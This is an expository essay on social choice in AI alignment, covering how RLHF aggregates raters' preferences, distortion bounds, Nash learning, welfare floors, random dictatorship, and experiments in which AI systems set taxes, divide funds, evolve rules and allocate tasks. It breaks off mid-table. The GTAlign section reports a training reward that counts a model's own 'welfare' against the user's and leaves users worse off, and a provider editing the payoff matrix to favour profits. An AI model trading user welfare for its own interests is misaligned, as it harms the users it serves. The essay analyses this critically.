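The developer sees a 60% win rate for A in both cases and gives A the higher reward. This raises total utility in the first population and lowers it in the second, where a quarter of the people strongly prefer B. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because both populations would still favour A 60% of the time.

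This happens because σ flattens at both ends, so someone with a gap of −5 already chooses B more than 99% of the time, and a gap of −50 would hardly change that. Halpern and colleagues show that no method can reliably identify the better of two answers from overall win rates unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the utility gap.

Asking each rater the same question more than once can reveal differences between populations that one answer per person can't. If people made each choice afresh, 52% of the first population would give the same answer twice, compared with 75% of the second, though real raters may remember their first answer. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. A developer could then maximise the sum, the product or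 any other welfare function. Keeping only one anonymous comparison from each person rules out most of these options before she chooses a rule.

This way of aggregating preferences depends on reading hesitation as weak preference. When someone chooses inconsistently between two options, the Bradley-Terry model assigns those options similar utilities. But a parent who wavers between two treatments for a sick child may care enormously about the choice and not know which is better. People who choose carelessly will also seem to care less than people who choose carefully, just as counting steps of preference favours voters who draw fine distinctions.

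### Distortion and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues ask how much welfare users can lose because of the missing information. For each possible population, they divide the highest average utility that any model could give its users by the average utility that the trained model gives them. They define *distortion* as this ratio in the worst case over all populations. If distortion is 2, users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

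In this setting, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. With β at 10, the second population above could consist of 75% who get a utility of 0.137 from A and 0 from B, and 25% who get 0.5 from B and 0 from A. A model that always answers A gives them an average utility of 0.103, while one that always answers B would give them 0.125, about 1.2 times as much.

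Other populations do much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. More reliable raters make the problem worse because someone who always picks her favourite answer gives no information about how much she prefers it. If she sometimes picked the answer she likes less, that would show that the two are close for her.

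The standard method can do much worse than this limit, especially when the developer requires the trained model to stay close to the original one. The table shows how distortion grows for large β. In the last column, Gölz and colleagues compare each method only with the best model that stays equally close to the original.

| Method | No limit on change | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, sometimes unlimited |
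| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible guarantee | About β/2 | About β/2 |

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces a single score for each answer with a game. Two models each answer the same prompt, and a model's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its answer. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model can beat on average. If three equal groups of raters rank the answers as in Condorcet's cycle, the model gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the model always gives that answer. In the example with five raters, it therefore chooses A, whereas reward learning chose B.

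The proof that this method does as well as possible replaces σ with straight lines. Take one person's chance of choosing x over y, and subtract her chance of choosing y over x. The result is never more than

2β × (u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Now let x come from the Nash model and y from the model with the highest average utility. Since no other model beats the Nash model, the difference in chances averages at least zero. A quarter of the Nash model's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times the highest average, so the distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower limit above.

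The guarantee applies to the average, so it doesn't ensure that anyone gets a fair share. With two answers and a 60% majority, an unrestricted Nash model gives the majority's answer every time. It would also choose A for the second population, since it has no more information than reward learning does about how strong people's preferences are.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups within the population. Chatbots often have information about their users, from custom instructions or earlier conversations, and can answer different people differently. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately in each one. But one user may be a beginner, a parent and a French speaker, and can still receive only one answer. The paper's algorithm trains a single model that meets the same distortion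 limit in every group at once, measured against the best fixed mix of answers for that group. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of what its best fixed mix would have given it, up from 78%. The developer has to name the groups before training, and any group left out gets no guarantee of its own.

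### Choosing the consequences first

An AI system can give different users different answers about coffee, but a system that allocates kidneys makes a single decision for everybody. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, suggest estimating each person's preferences separately and then deciding openly how to combine them. They describe each option by its features and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features.

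Suppose two patients need the same kidney. The first would gain four more years of life from it than the second but has waited two years less. Ann values a year of life and a year of waiting at 1 each. Ben values a year of life at 1 and a year of waiting at 2.5. Choosing the first patient is therefore better by 4 − 2 = 2 on Ann's values and worse by 5 − 4 = 1 on Ben's.

A system's *impact* is the average effect of its decisions on each feature, compared with deciding by coin toss. If it always chooses the first patient in cases like this, its impact is half the difference between the patients, or two more years of life and one year less of waiting. Ann's welfare is then 2 − 1 = 1, and Ben's is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Once the designer knows the impact, she can use the same figures to calculate everyone's welfare.

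The possible impacts form a shape with flat sides, and the best impact for any set of weights lies at a corner or along an edge. Computers can find it with *linear programming*, a standard technique. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each impact inside the shape corresponds to exactly one setting of the model, ignoring changes that don't affect its decisions. The designer can therefore choose the consequences she wants for people and then work out which model produces them. She still has to supply the weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues justify using a weighted sum by citing Harsanyi's theorem.

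### Limits on harm

She may also want to limit how much anyone can lose. In the kidney example, always choosing the first patient gives the highest total, 0.5, but leaves Ben 0.5 worse off than a coin toss would. If she allows nobody to lose more than 0.1, the system chooses the first patient 60% of the time, which gives Ann 0.2 and Ben −0.1, and the total falls to 0.1.

If Ben counted twice, Ann's gain and Ben's loss would balance exactly, and choosing the first patient 60% of the time would be among the best options even without a limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, maximising total welfare subject to a floor for each person is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor count for more. Raising a common floor as high as possible gives the minimum rule. Floors therefore allow a range of compromises between the sum and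 the minimum, and a designer who finds weights hard to defend may find it easier to say how much harm is too much.

Floors, or minimum welfare levels for each person, were tested on data from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. Maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choices would have, and so did standard RLHF. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare somewhat. Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to satisfy.

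### Choosing a person by lot

People have a reason to exaggerate their preferences if a designer adds up what they report. Clarke's rule prevents this with payments, but a developer can't easily charge every rater. A *random dictatorship* prevents it without payments. For each decision, the system picks a person at random and chooses what she would choose. "Dictator" is a technical term here, as it is in Arrow's theorem.

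The method is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Ann's report matters only if she is drawn, and then she wants the system to know what she really prefers. This works as long as the designer fixes everyone's chances before seeing the reports. The method is also *unanimous*, because if everyone has the same preferences, it makes no difference who is drawn. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule it out, since it covers only rules that don't use chance. The system doesn't have to hold a lottery each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match the lottery on average, or come as close as the designer likes, by giving each option a suitable probability.

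The drawback is that the lottery ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose 99 people prefer X by 1 unit each and one person prefers Y by 1,000. Y is better by 901 in total, but the lottery selects X 99 times out of 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, and by that measure the lottery does harm here, because a coin toss would select Y half the time. They prove that the lottery can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible gain over a coin toss, whatever chances the designer gives people, so its worst-case distortion is unlimited.

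Wojtowicz and colleagues found a smaller loss in the four sets of real choices they examined. They gave everyone an equal chance in the lottery and again measured welfare from the level a coin toss would give.

| Choices about | Welfare lost compared with the highest total |
|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% |
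| Whom a driverless car should spare (Moral Machine) | 41.8% |

The more one-sided the group's choices were, the less welfare the lottery lost. When people chose consistently, it also spread welfare more evenly than either maximising total welfare or standard RLHF. A designer might accept a 16% loss in exchange for honest reports, but 42% is a lot to lose. These figures are also rough. Only 19 people took part in the food study, and in a check on the Moral Machine data, the fitted preferences predicted people's other choices only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the kidney data, the figure was 88%.

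Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF is already close to a lottery of this kind. The model has the same effect as drawing one rater for each question and following her choice, provided that raters choose consistently, the training prompts match those in use, and the model picks answers according to the fitted probabilities instead of always picking the higher-scoring one. If every rater labels the same mix of prompts, a rater who supplies 500 labels has ten times the influence of one who supplies 50. Few developers would write this weighting into a welfare function, but pooling the labels produces it.

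### What the developer still has to choose

None of these theorems determines whose preferences a developer should collect. Community Alignment drew its raters from five countries, and raters from five others might have produced a different model. In pooled training, choosing the raters also sets how much weight each person's preferences get. People outside the pool get a weight of zero, though they may still benefit if the raters share their tastes.

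The developer also chooses the prompts and the answers to compare. These affect the Borda score, as the second joke did, and determine which differences between answers get most of the reward model's limited budget. She also decides which features the system can take into account. To analyse Community Alignment, Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced each pair of answers to 15 features, which they say they did to simplify the exposition. If raters care about something the features leave out, such as sarcasm, no choice of weights can account for it.

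Finally, someone has to choose the aggregation rule. Borda, Copeland, Nash learning, a random dictatorship and a sum with floors can each produce a different model from the same raters' preferences. In practice, developers often make this choice when they pick a loss function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules and says that many systems apply such rules "without explicit normative scrutiny".

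In standard RLHF, whoever trains the model makes all of these choices, and commercial chatbots are usually trained by a company. Raters decide which of two answers is better, but the company recruits them, tells them what to judge and decides how to combine their votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights and floors openly would "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They reply that RLHF already sets weights through its choice of raters, and that publishing the numbers at least gives other people something to contest. This is a good argument for publishing them, but publication doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to change them. The company can hire different raters or switch to another rule before the next training run, without asking the people whose preferences it used before.

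## Experiments in which AI systems choose or apply a welfare rule

A developer who trains a chatbot on people's choices adopts a rule for combining those choices, often without naming it. Researchers have also given an AI system an explicit measure of welfare to maximise, or asked one to share out work or money, and recorded what it did. In each case it matters who wrote the objective and whether the system could change it.

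### Taxes from a learned planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates small economies whose workers gather resources, trade and build. The workers learn by trial and error how to do well under the current taxes, while a planner learns which taxes produce the best result for the group. In very simple economies, where theory gives the best tax, the planner found the same one. In more complicated economies, the workers learned to game the taxes, but the planner still did better than the standard alternatives.

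The alternatives included no tax, a simulated US federal tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets tax rates according to how strongly people's earnings respond to them. *The AI Economist* (2020) reports that the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no tax, which makes the product of equality and productivity about 31% higher. On average, the planner set a higher top rate than either the federal schedule or Saez's formula.

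The gains over Saez's formula were smaller. *The AI Economist* (2021) reports that in one layout the planner improved the product of equality and productivity by over 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. When the researchers trained it on a utilitarian objective instead, the gains were over 8% and 2%.

Equality times productivity is not the product rule, which multiplies people's utilities. It multiplies two statistics about the group, and it contains weights that are easy to miss. Suppose productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For three people, the score then works out as

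(5 × lowest income + 3 × middle income + 1 × highest income) / 3.

When equality is measured with the standard Gini coefficient, incomes of 2, 6 and 10 score about 12.7 on equality times productivity. An extra unit of income adds five times as much to the score if it goes to the poorest person rather than the richest. A common variant of the Gini coefficient, rescaled for small groups, gives the richest person's income no weight. Two designers could therefore both promise to maximise equality times productivity and still disagree about whether a gain for the richest person is worth anything.

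The researchers chose these objectives. The planner could change only the taxes, so it could not switch objectives in response to what it learned about the workers. A companion paper on a different simulation, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies in real policymaking. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner and reported that it achieved the best social outcome of the four tax systems compared, which again included Saez's formula.

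### A rule that players vote for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula by training an AI system to win votes. Four people play a game over several rounds. Each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the group. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players.

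Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and the other three each contribute their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide it, and how many people preferred the system's rule to each of these after playing under both.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player gets back | Each poorer player gets back | Votes for the system's rule |
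|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |

These counts add up to 3,260 votes, although the preprint reports 2,508 participants for the three comparisons. The win over the last rule depended on the starting amounts. When everyone started with 10 coins, the system's rule got 64.5% of the vote. In the most unequal groups it got 47.4%, which was not reliably different from a tie.

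Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. The system then tried different ways of dividing the fund and learned which ones won the imitators' votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new players, used the data to improve the imitators, and repeated the process. The final rule rewarded people mainly for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

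Training the first system on simulated players that imitated real people made a difference. A second system, trained on simulated players that only maximised their own earnings, paid mainly the three poorer players in unequal groups. This looks like a good way to win a majority, but real richer players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Of 736 people who tried both systems' rules, 57.2% preferred the first system's. When the first system was compared with human referees, 63.3% of 244 players chose the system's rule. The referees had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

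After voting, each group played four more rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, as in a random dictatorship, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

Koster and colleagues argue that this approach spares researchers from having to choose an objective for each domain. That is partly right, because the players' votes determined which way of dividing the fund counted as best. But the researchers decided that votes should be the objective, recruited the voters and designed the game. Votes also don't show how strongly people prefer one rule to another. The system could not protect a minority if doing so would lose votes.

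Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. In their game, the richer player had some protection because the others needed her coins. A minority with nothing the majority needs would not have that protection. Koster and colleagues also say their results don't support government by AI, and that elected people should remain responsible for carrying out policies.

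Researchers from both projects later reviewed this kind of work, including its use in auctions and taxation, in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025).

### Rules found by search

Language models make it possible to search for rules written in ordinary sentences. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* does this for six agents on a small grid. Three must collect 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. The agents can also message, steal from or attack one another. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so only two can survive all 40 turns.

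The researchers score each society by

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

and replace any negative result with zero. Productivity is the average completion of the two projects, survival is the fraction of agents still alive at the end, and conflict is a measure of how often agents attacked or stole. A language model reads the current rules and their results, proposes a revision, and the simulation runs again. The search keeps three separate populations of rules and occasionally copies the best ones between them.

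| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and look after yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The winning constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately.
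2. Keep your contributions above those of the lowest contributor.
3. If you are carrying nothing your team needs, gather it where you can.
4. Move towards whatever your team is most short of.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a message only if you find at least two needed units in one place.
7. Don't attack or steal unless another agent attacks you.

Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest spent 62% of their actions on messages and other social actions, often announcing that they were about to fetch wood. Agents given the seven rules spent less than 1% of their actions this way. An agent that knows its teammates will always deposit first doesn't need to ask what they are doing. The result is good evidence that specific instructions can coordinate agents better than general principles in a game with a fixed task.

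The comparison with Claude is weaker than it looks. According to the paper, Claude had explicit knowledge of the objective, but the printed prompt describes the game without giving the score and states that there is no explicit winner. The search received each constitution's score and could try up to 30 rounds of revisions. The reported productivity of 91% is also inconsistent with the printed rules. If the Overseer removes one agent every ten turns, the agents have 180 turns between them, and each can gather only one unit per turn. They could therefore supply at most 180 of the 300 units, or 60%, even if they never spent a turn moving or depositing. The simulation must have differed from the printed description in some way.

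The researchers tested 27 combinations of weights, and the seven rules beat the general principles every time. This was almost guaranteed, because the two sets of rules had equal survival and conflict scores and any positive weight on productivity favoured the seven rules. The choice of what to measure mattered more than the weights. The paper describes the survival term as a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, but the Overseer eliminates four agents however well they all work, so the second rule can save one agent only by getting another eliminated. The survival term adds 0.1 to the score of every society in which two agents survive, so it cannot help the search choose between those societies.

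The search had a kind of legislative power because it could rewrite the agents' rules. It couldn't change the Overseer's rules, though a person writing a constitution for this society might have started by abolishing the Overseer. It also couldn't change the score, so the researchers kept control over the objective.

### Fair and efficient, in unspecified proportions

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave language models more freedom to decide what to aim for. They told each model that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to 12 members, who would receive a commission whether or not they succeeded. The members were smaller language models of varying ability, answering questions in mathematics and general knowledge. The mayor had to assign the work "fairly and efficiently", with no instructions on how to weigh one against the other.

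Shi and colleagues measured a member's welfare by the number of tasks it received. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of those numbers. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. The final score was fairness multiplied by efficiency. Each of the 63 test cases contained 50 tasks on which the same members tended to do well, so a mayor who always picked the strongest members would leave the others with little work.

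They tested 20 models from 2025 and some simple strategies. The table shows three of each. The scores differ somewhat from the products of the other two columns, probably because the figures are averages over many cases.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had fewest | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Give the task to the members with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
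| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (first of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 0.525 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Every model scored below the first two strategies, and 15 of the 20 scored below random choice. Models that people liked to chat with did no better. GPT-5-High came last, although it was joint second on the chatbot leaderboard that Shi and colleagues used for comparison.

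Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency and accept severe inequality for the sake of output. The models did distribute tasks unequally, but none reached an efficiency above 70, while an allocator designed only to maximise output could have reached about 122. GPT-5-High was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek's model, so a different trade-off between fairness and efficiency can't explain the gap between them. GPT-5-High relied more on the members' initial test results, which the prompt provided, and may have continued to do so after the members' work gave better information. Some of the inequality therefore probably came from poor judgement about who was good at the tasks.

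The ranking also depends on the formula. Under Shi and colleagues' score, a 10% rise in fairness raises the score as much as a 10% rise in efficiency. If they had used the square root of fairness, which makes fairness count for about half as much, rewarding the best performers would have beaten sharing out tasks by roughly 61 to 38. The models weren't given the formula, so a low score shows that a model's choices differed from Shi and colleagues' standard, not that it failed to follow an instruction.

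The models' behaviour was easy to shift. Shi and colleagues added one of four kinds of message to the instructions for ten of the models: a reward for fairness, a penalty for inequality, evidence that fairness is the norm, or an appeal to fairness as a value in itself.

| Message | Average change in fairness | Average change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Penalty | +0.08 | −6.3 |
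| Evidence about norms | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Appeal to values | +0.02 | −1.0 |

Some models changed much more. Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from about 0.48 to 0.70 under the threat of a penalty, while its efficiency fell by about a quarter. Making models explain themselves in one sentence lowered fairness, from 0.59 to about 0.45 for DeepSeek's model. Shi and colleagues write that efficiency rose in exchange, but their detailed results are mixed. DeepSeek's efficiency hardly changed, and that of Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS fell from 69 to 47.

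Unlike the tax planner, these models had to supply their own weights, so they had some control over the objective. But whoever wrote the instructions could change those weights with a few sentences, without mentioning a formula. An official who told such a system to be "fair and efficient" would leave the trade-off partly to the model and partly to incidental wording, such as a request for short answers.

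### Counting the model's own "welfare"

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, wrote their weights down. They trained a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to produce answers that are good for both the user and the model. Each side's welfare is a weighted sum:

- User welfare: U = 0.5 × answer quality + 0.2 × a score for length + 0.3 × a score for how little the user has to wait through the model's reasoning
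- Model welfare: L = 0.4 × answer quality + 0.2 × a score for length + 0.4 × a score for the form of the reasoning

The training reward is √(U × L), which ranks answers in the same order as the product rule.

Zhu and colleagues wanted the model to reason in a particular way, so they included the reasoning score in what they called the model's interests. "Model welfare" in this sense has nothing to do with whether a model can feel anything. Half of the reasoning score is for setting out the reasoning in a required format. The other half is for writing a suitable *payoff matrix*, a table of how well the user and the model would do under different combinations of actions, and drawing the right conclusion from it.

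This can give a higher score to an answer that is worse for the user. Suppose two answers both have a quality score of 0.8 and a length score of 0.5. The first gets full marks for speed but none for reasoning, while the second gets 0.2 for speed and full marks for reasoning.

| | User welfare | Model welfare | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Second answer | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

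Training therefore favours the second answer, although the user waits longer for the same quality. The formula weights the two sides equally, so a given percentage gain for the model offsets an equal percentage loss for the user. It also requires a meaningful zero for each side, which the designers also supplied when they defined the component scores.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version on user welfare alone. The table compares the average user welfare that the two versions achieved.

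| Type of question | Trained on user welfare | Trained on √(U × L) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.735 | 0.656 |
| Safety | 0.751 | 0.622 |

By Zhu and colleagues' own measure, users did worse on three of the four types of question when the model was trained on a combined reward, which also counted its own "welfare", than when it was trained on user welfare alone. The combined reward produced better answers on all four types, including a quality score of 0.98 instead of 0.73 on safety, but on those three types the version trained on user welfare alone scored better overall for length and waiting time. Three human raters gave the combined-reward version an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate example answers. They didn't rate the version trained on user welfare alone, so the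 ratings don't show whether people would prefer it to the combined-reward version.

The payoff matrix also lets a provider change the objective after training. Before answering, the model writes the matrix and then picks the action with the highest combined payoff. The provider can pause the model once it has written the matrix, edit the numbers and let it continue. For example, if users start paying for each *token* (a word or part of a word), the provider can lower the user's payoffs for long exchanges, and the model gives a direct answer instead of asking a clarifying question. Editing the matrix, like adjusting the social weight in Mumcu and Yilmaz's experiment, changes behaviour without retraining.

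Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could use this method to put its profits ahead of users' interests. They reply that people can inspect the matrix, and that the product falls towards zero if the user's welfare is neglected. An outside auditor who could see both the original and the edited matrix would have a useful record. The product rule protects users much less, because it uses the matrix's figure for the user's welfare, which the provider can edit. Whoever controls amendments to the matrix can therefore influence individual answers, and the user whose welfare is at stake has no part in those amendments.

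### A hub against a market

An objective can stay the same while the way of assigning work changes. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a 2026 blog post, describes an informal test of three ways to organise AI models. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a "hub" divided each task among three other models, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the third, three models bid for each task. The system chose a winner and judged its answer, and another model could try if the first one failed. The system also tracked each model's reputation.

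| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and produced slightly worse work. But there were only 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and the market's advantage was mostly in reasoning, where it averaged 7.1 against 5.2 for the hub and 5.1 for the single model. Much of that difference came from one probability problem that only the market ever solved. The single model did best on coding overall, where it helps to work with the whole program at once, though the hub did best on a coding task that split neatly into parts. The market failed to find a model to do the work in four of its 15 coding runs.

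The result resembles Hayek's argument against planners, but for a different reason. The models were poor at predicting which tasks they could do, so their bids carried little of the local knowledge Hayek had in mind. Strange Loop Canon attributes much of the market's success to second attempts by different models. A hub that let another model try again after a failure might have gained much of the same benefit, but the test didn't include one.

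The experiment is modest evidence for dispersing control over actions, at least for problems with one right answer and several ways of reaching it. It isn't evidence about control over the objective, because the bidding models didn't determine what counted as a good answer. The blogger wrote the tasks, and in the market the system still judged each answer before deciding whether another model should try.

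## Doing without a single welfare objective: bargaining and human empowerment

In the blogger's market, AI models competed for work but had no influence over what counted as a good answer. Under two proposals, nobody would have to write a standard of collective welfare. In the first, people's AI agents bargain with one another, and the outcome is whatever they agree on. In the second, an AI system tries to increase what people can do and leaves them to decide what is good for themselves.

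### A price for driving past

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining were easy and free, a polluter and the neighbours could settle their dispute without a regulator. In practice, people have to find everyone affected, agree on a price and enforce the deal, and the costs of doing this, called *transaction costs*, usually exceed the gains. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay published by Cosmos Institute, Seb Krier argues that personal AI agents could make these costs very small. Krier leads policy work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The agents would know their owners' tastes and circumstances and negotiate with millions of other agents, so nobody would have to collect the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought a planner could never have.

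In one of Krier's cases, a delivery truck's planned route passes the home of a child with asthma. Suppose 40 households live on the street. Thirty-nine would each accept 10p to put up with the fumes, and the child's family would want £3, so their agents post a fee of £6.90. The truck's operator would take a detour that cost £5, but would pay the fee if the detour cost £12. The operator only has to compare the two costs, so nobody has to decide how much the child's asthma matters relative to a late parcel.

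This assumes that the households own a right to clean air. If trucks may drive wherever they like, the households have to pay £5 for the truck to take the detour. The child's family would still want £3 to put up with the fumes, but they are poor and can spare only £1. The households raise only £4.90, so the truck drives through, although the child's lungs and the cost of the detour have not changed.

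Krier accepts this point. He calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and he would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. His agents could make those rights easier to renegotiate, but they can't supply the initial allocation.

### Holdouts, wealth and the powerful

When a developer needs every neighbour's consent, any one of them can hold out for a huge payment. Krier suggests that homeowners pool their agents. Each homeowner privately states the least she would accept, and software combines the figures into a single offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating is pointless because it can prevent the deal and doesn't raise anyone's payment.

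Suppose four homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £60,000, and the developer would pay up to £300,000 in total. If all four must agree to a common price, each gets £60,000, the least the most reluctant homeowner would accept. But if she claims to need £70,000, each gets £70,000 and the developer still accepts. No homeowner could gain by lying if their figures didn't affect the price, but a price fixed in advance might be too low for one of them and prevent a deal worth making.

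Krier adds two safeguards. Owners who name enormous prices would pay a tax on them, so at a rate of 1% a claim of £10 million would cost £100,000 a year. Any coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate people who lose by the veto, such as those who would pay higher rents. The second safeguard is strong, but it changes who owns the right, because homeowners would have to pay to refuse a building. Somebody would also have to calculate what they owe.

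Wealth matters too, because poorer people will sell their rights for less. Krier suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents, much as public defenders provide legal help. He recognises that a central list of essential services would bring back central planning, so he also considers giving everyone computing credits to spend as they choose. The agents of ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition and name one price for a factory's extra pollution. That should help poor residents a lot if they own the right to clean air, though they may still settle for less than rich residents would.

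Krier would let willingness to pay settle commercial matters such as delivery routes. He would exclude money from decisions about community values, such as neighbourhood character, and give each person an equal vote. Yet in his developer case, the residents accept money for neighbourhood character. Suppose 70 of 100 residents oppose a building but would each accept £1,000 to allow it, and the other 30 don't mind it. A developer with £100,000 could buy the consent of the 70, but would lose a vote by 70 to 30. Whoever assigns an issue to one method or the other can therefore decide the result.

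He also discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a government can promise to respect the deals people make, but no outside court can hold it to that promise. Krier replies that public prices and automated audits would make abuse easier to see and more politically damaging. That would do less to deter a government that doesn't fear exposure. His scheme still needs a government to enforce contracts, define property and forbid acts that he thinks nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as releasing a pathogen.

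### Paying for what everyone wants

If residents own the right to clean air, any one of them can block a deal by holding out, but if the factory owns the right to pollute, the residents have to raise money together, and each has a reason to let the others pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines this free-rider problem for goods that people value on moral grounds, such as relieving poverty abroad.

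Suppose 1,000 people have £1 each, and every pound spent on protecting a distant forest is worth 1p to each of them. If everybody pays, each gets £10 of benefit for £1. But a person who pays alone gets back only 1p, so nobody pays. Their agents could draft a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 sign, but then a single refusal would stop it.

The contract could require only 900 signatures and spend exactly £900. If at least 900 other people sign, Ann gets £9 worth of forest for nothing, and signing would only waste her £1. If exactly 899 others sign, her signature brings her a net gain of £8. She should therefore sign only if the chance of being decisive is more than an eighth of the chance that enough others will sign anyway, which is unlikely in a large group. Forethought finds that such contracts usually fail with thousands or millions of people unless the gains are enormous. People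 might even change their own values to stop caring about goods like the forest, so that nobody would ask them to pay.

Forethought tentatively favours spreading power widely while letting governments tax people for shared goods that the people vote for. This reintroduces a collective decision, though a far smaller one than choosing a complete welfare function.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a related obstacle in a model where firms automate more than is good for them as a group. The harm passes from firm to firm through the product market, so a deal between one firm and its own workers can't address it. A deal among all the firms would, but each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do, so the coalition falls apart even if negotiation is free.

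There is little experimental evidence on how AI agents would handle any of this. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test for agents that draft their own contracts and describes such contracting by language models as largely unexplored.

### The weights inside a market

Even if bargaining worked perfectly, it would favour some people's welfare over others'. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that, under standard conditions, the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. The weights depend on what each trader owned at the start.

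Suppose Ann and Ben share 12 loaves and 12 bottles of wine, and their utilities are

Ann: ½ log(loaves) + ½ log(bottles)

Ben: ¼ log(loaves) + ¾ log(bottles).

With these utilities, Ann spends half her wealth on each good, while Ben spends a quarter of his on bread and the rest on wine. The table shows where they end up after trading from two starting points.

| Who owns what before trading | Price of a bottle | Ann's share of total wealth | Ann ends with | Ben ends with |
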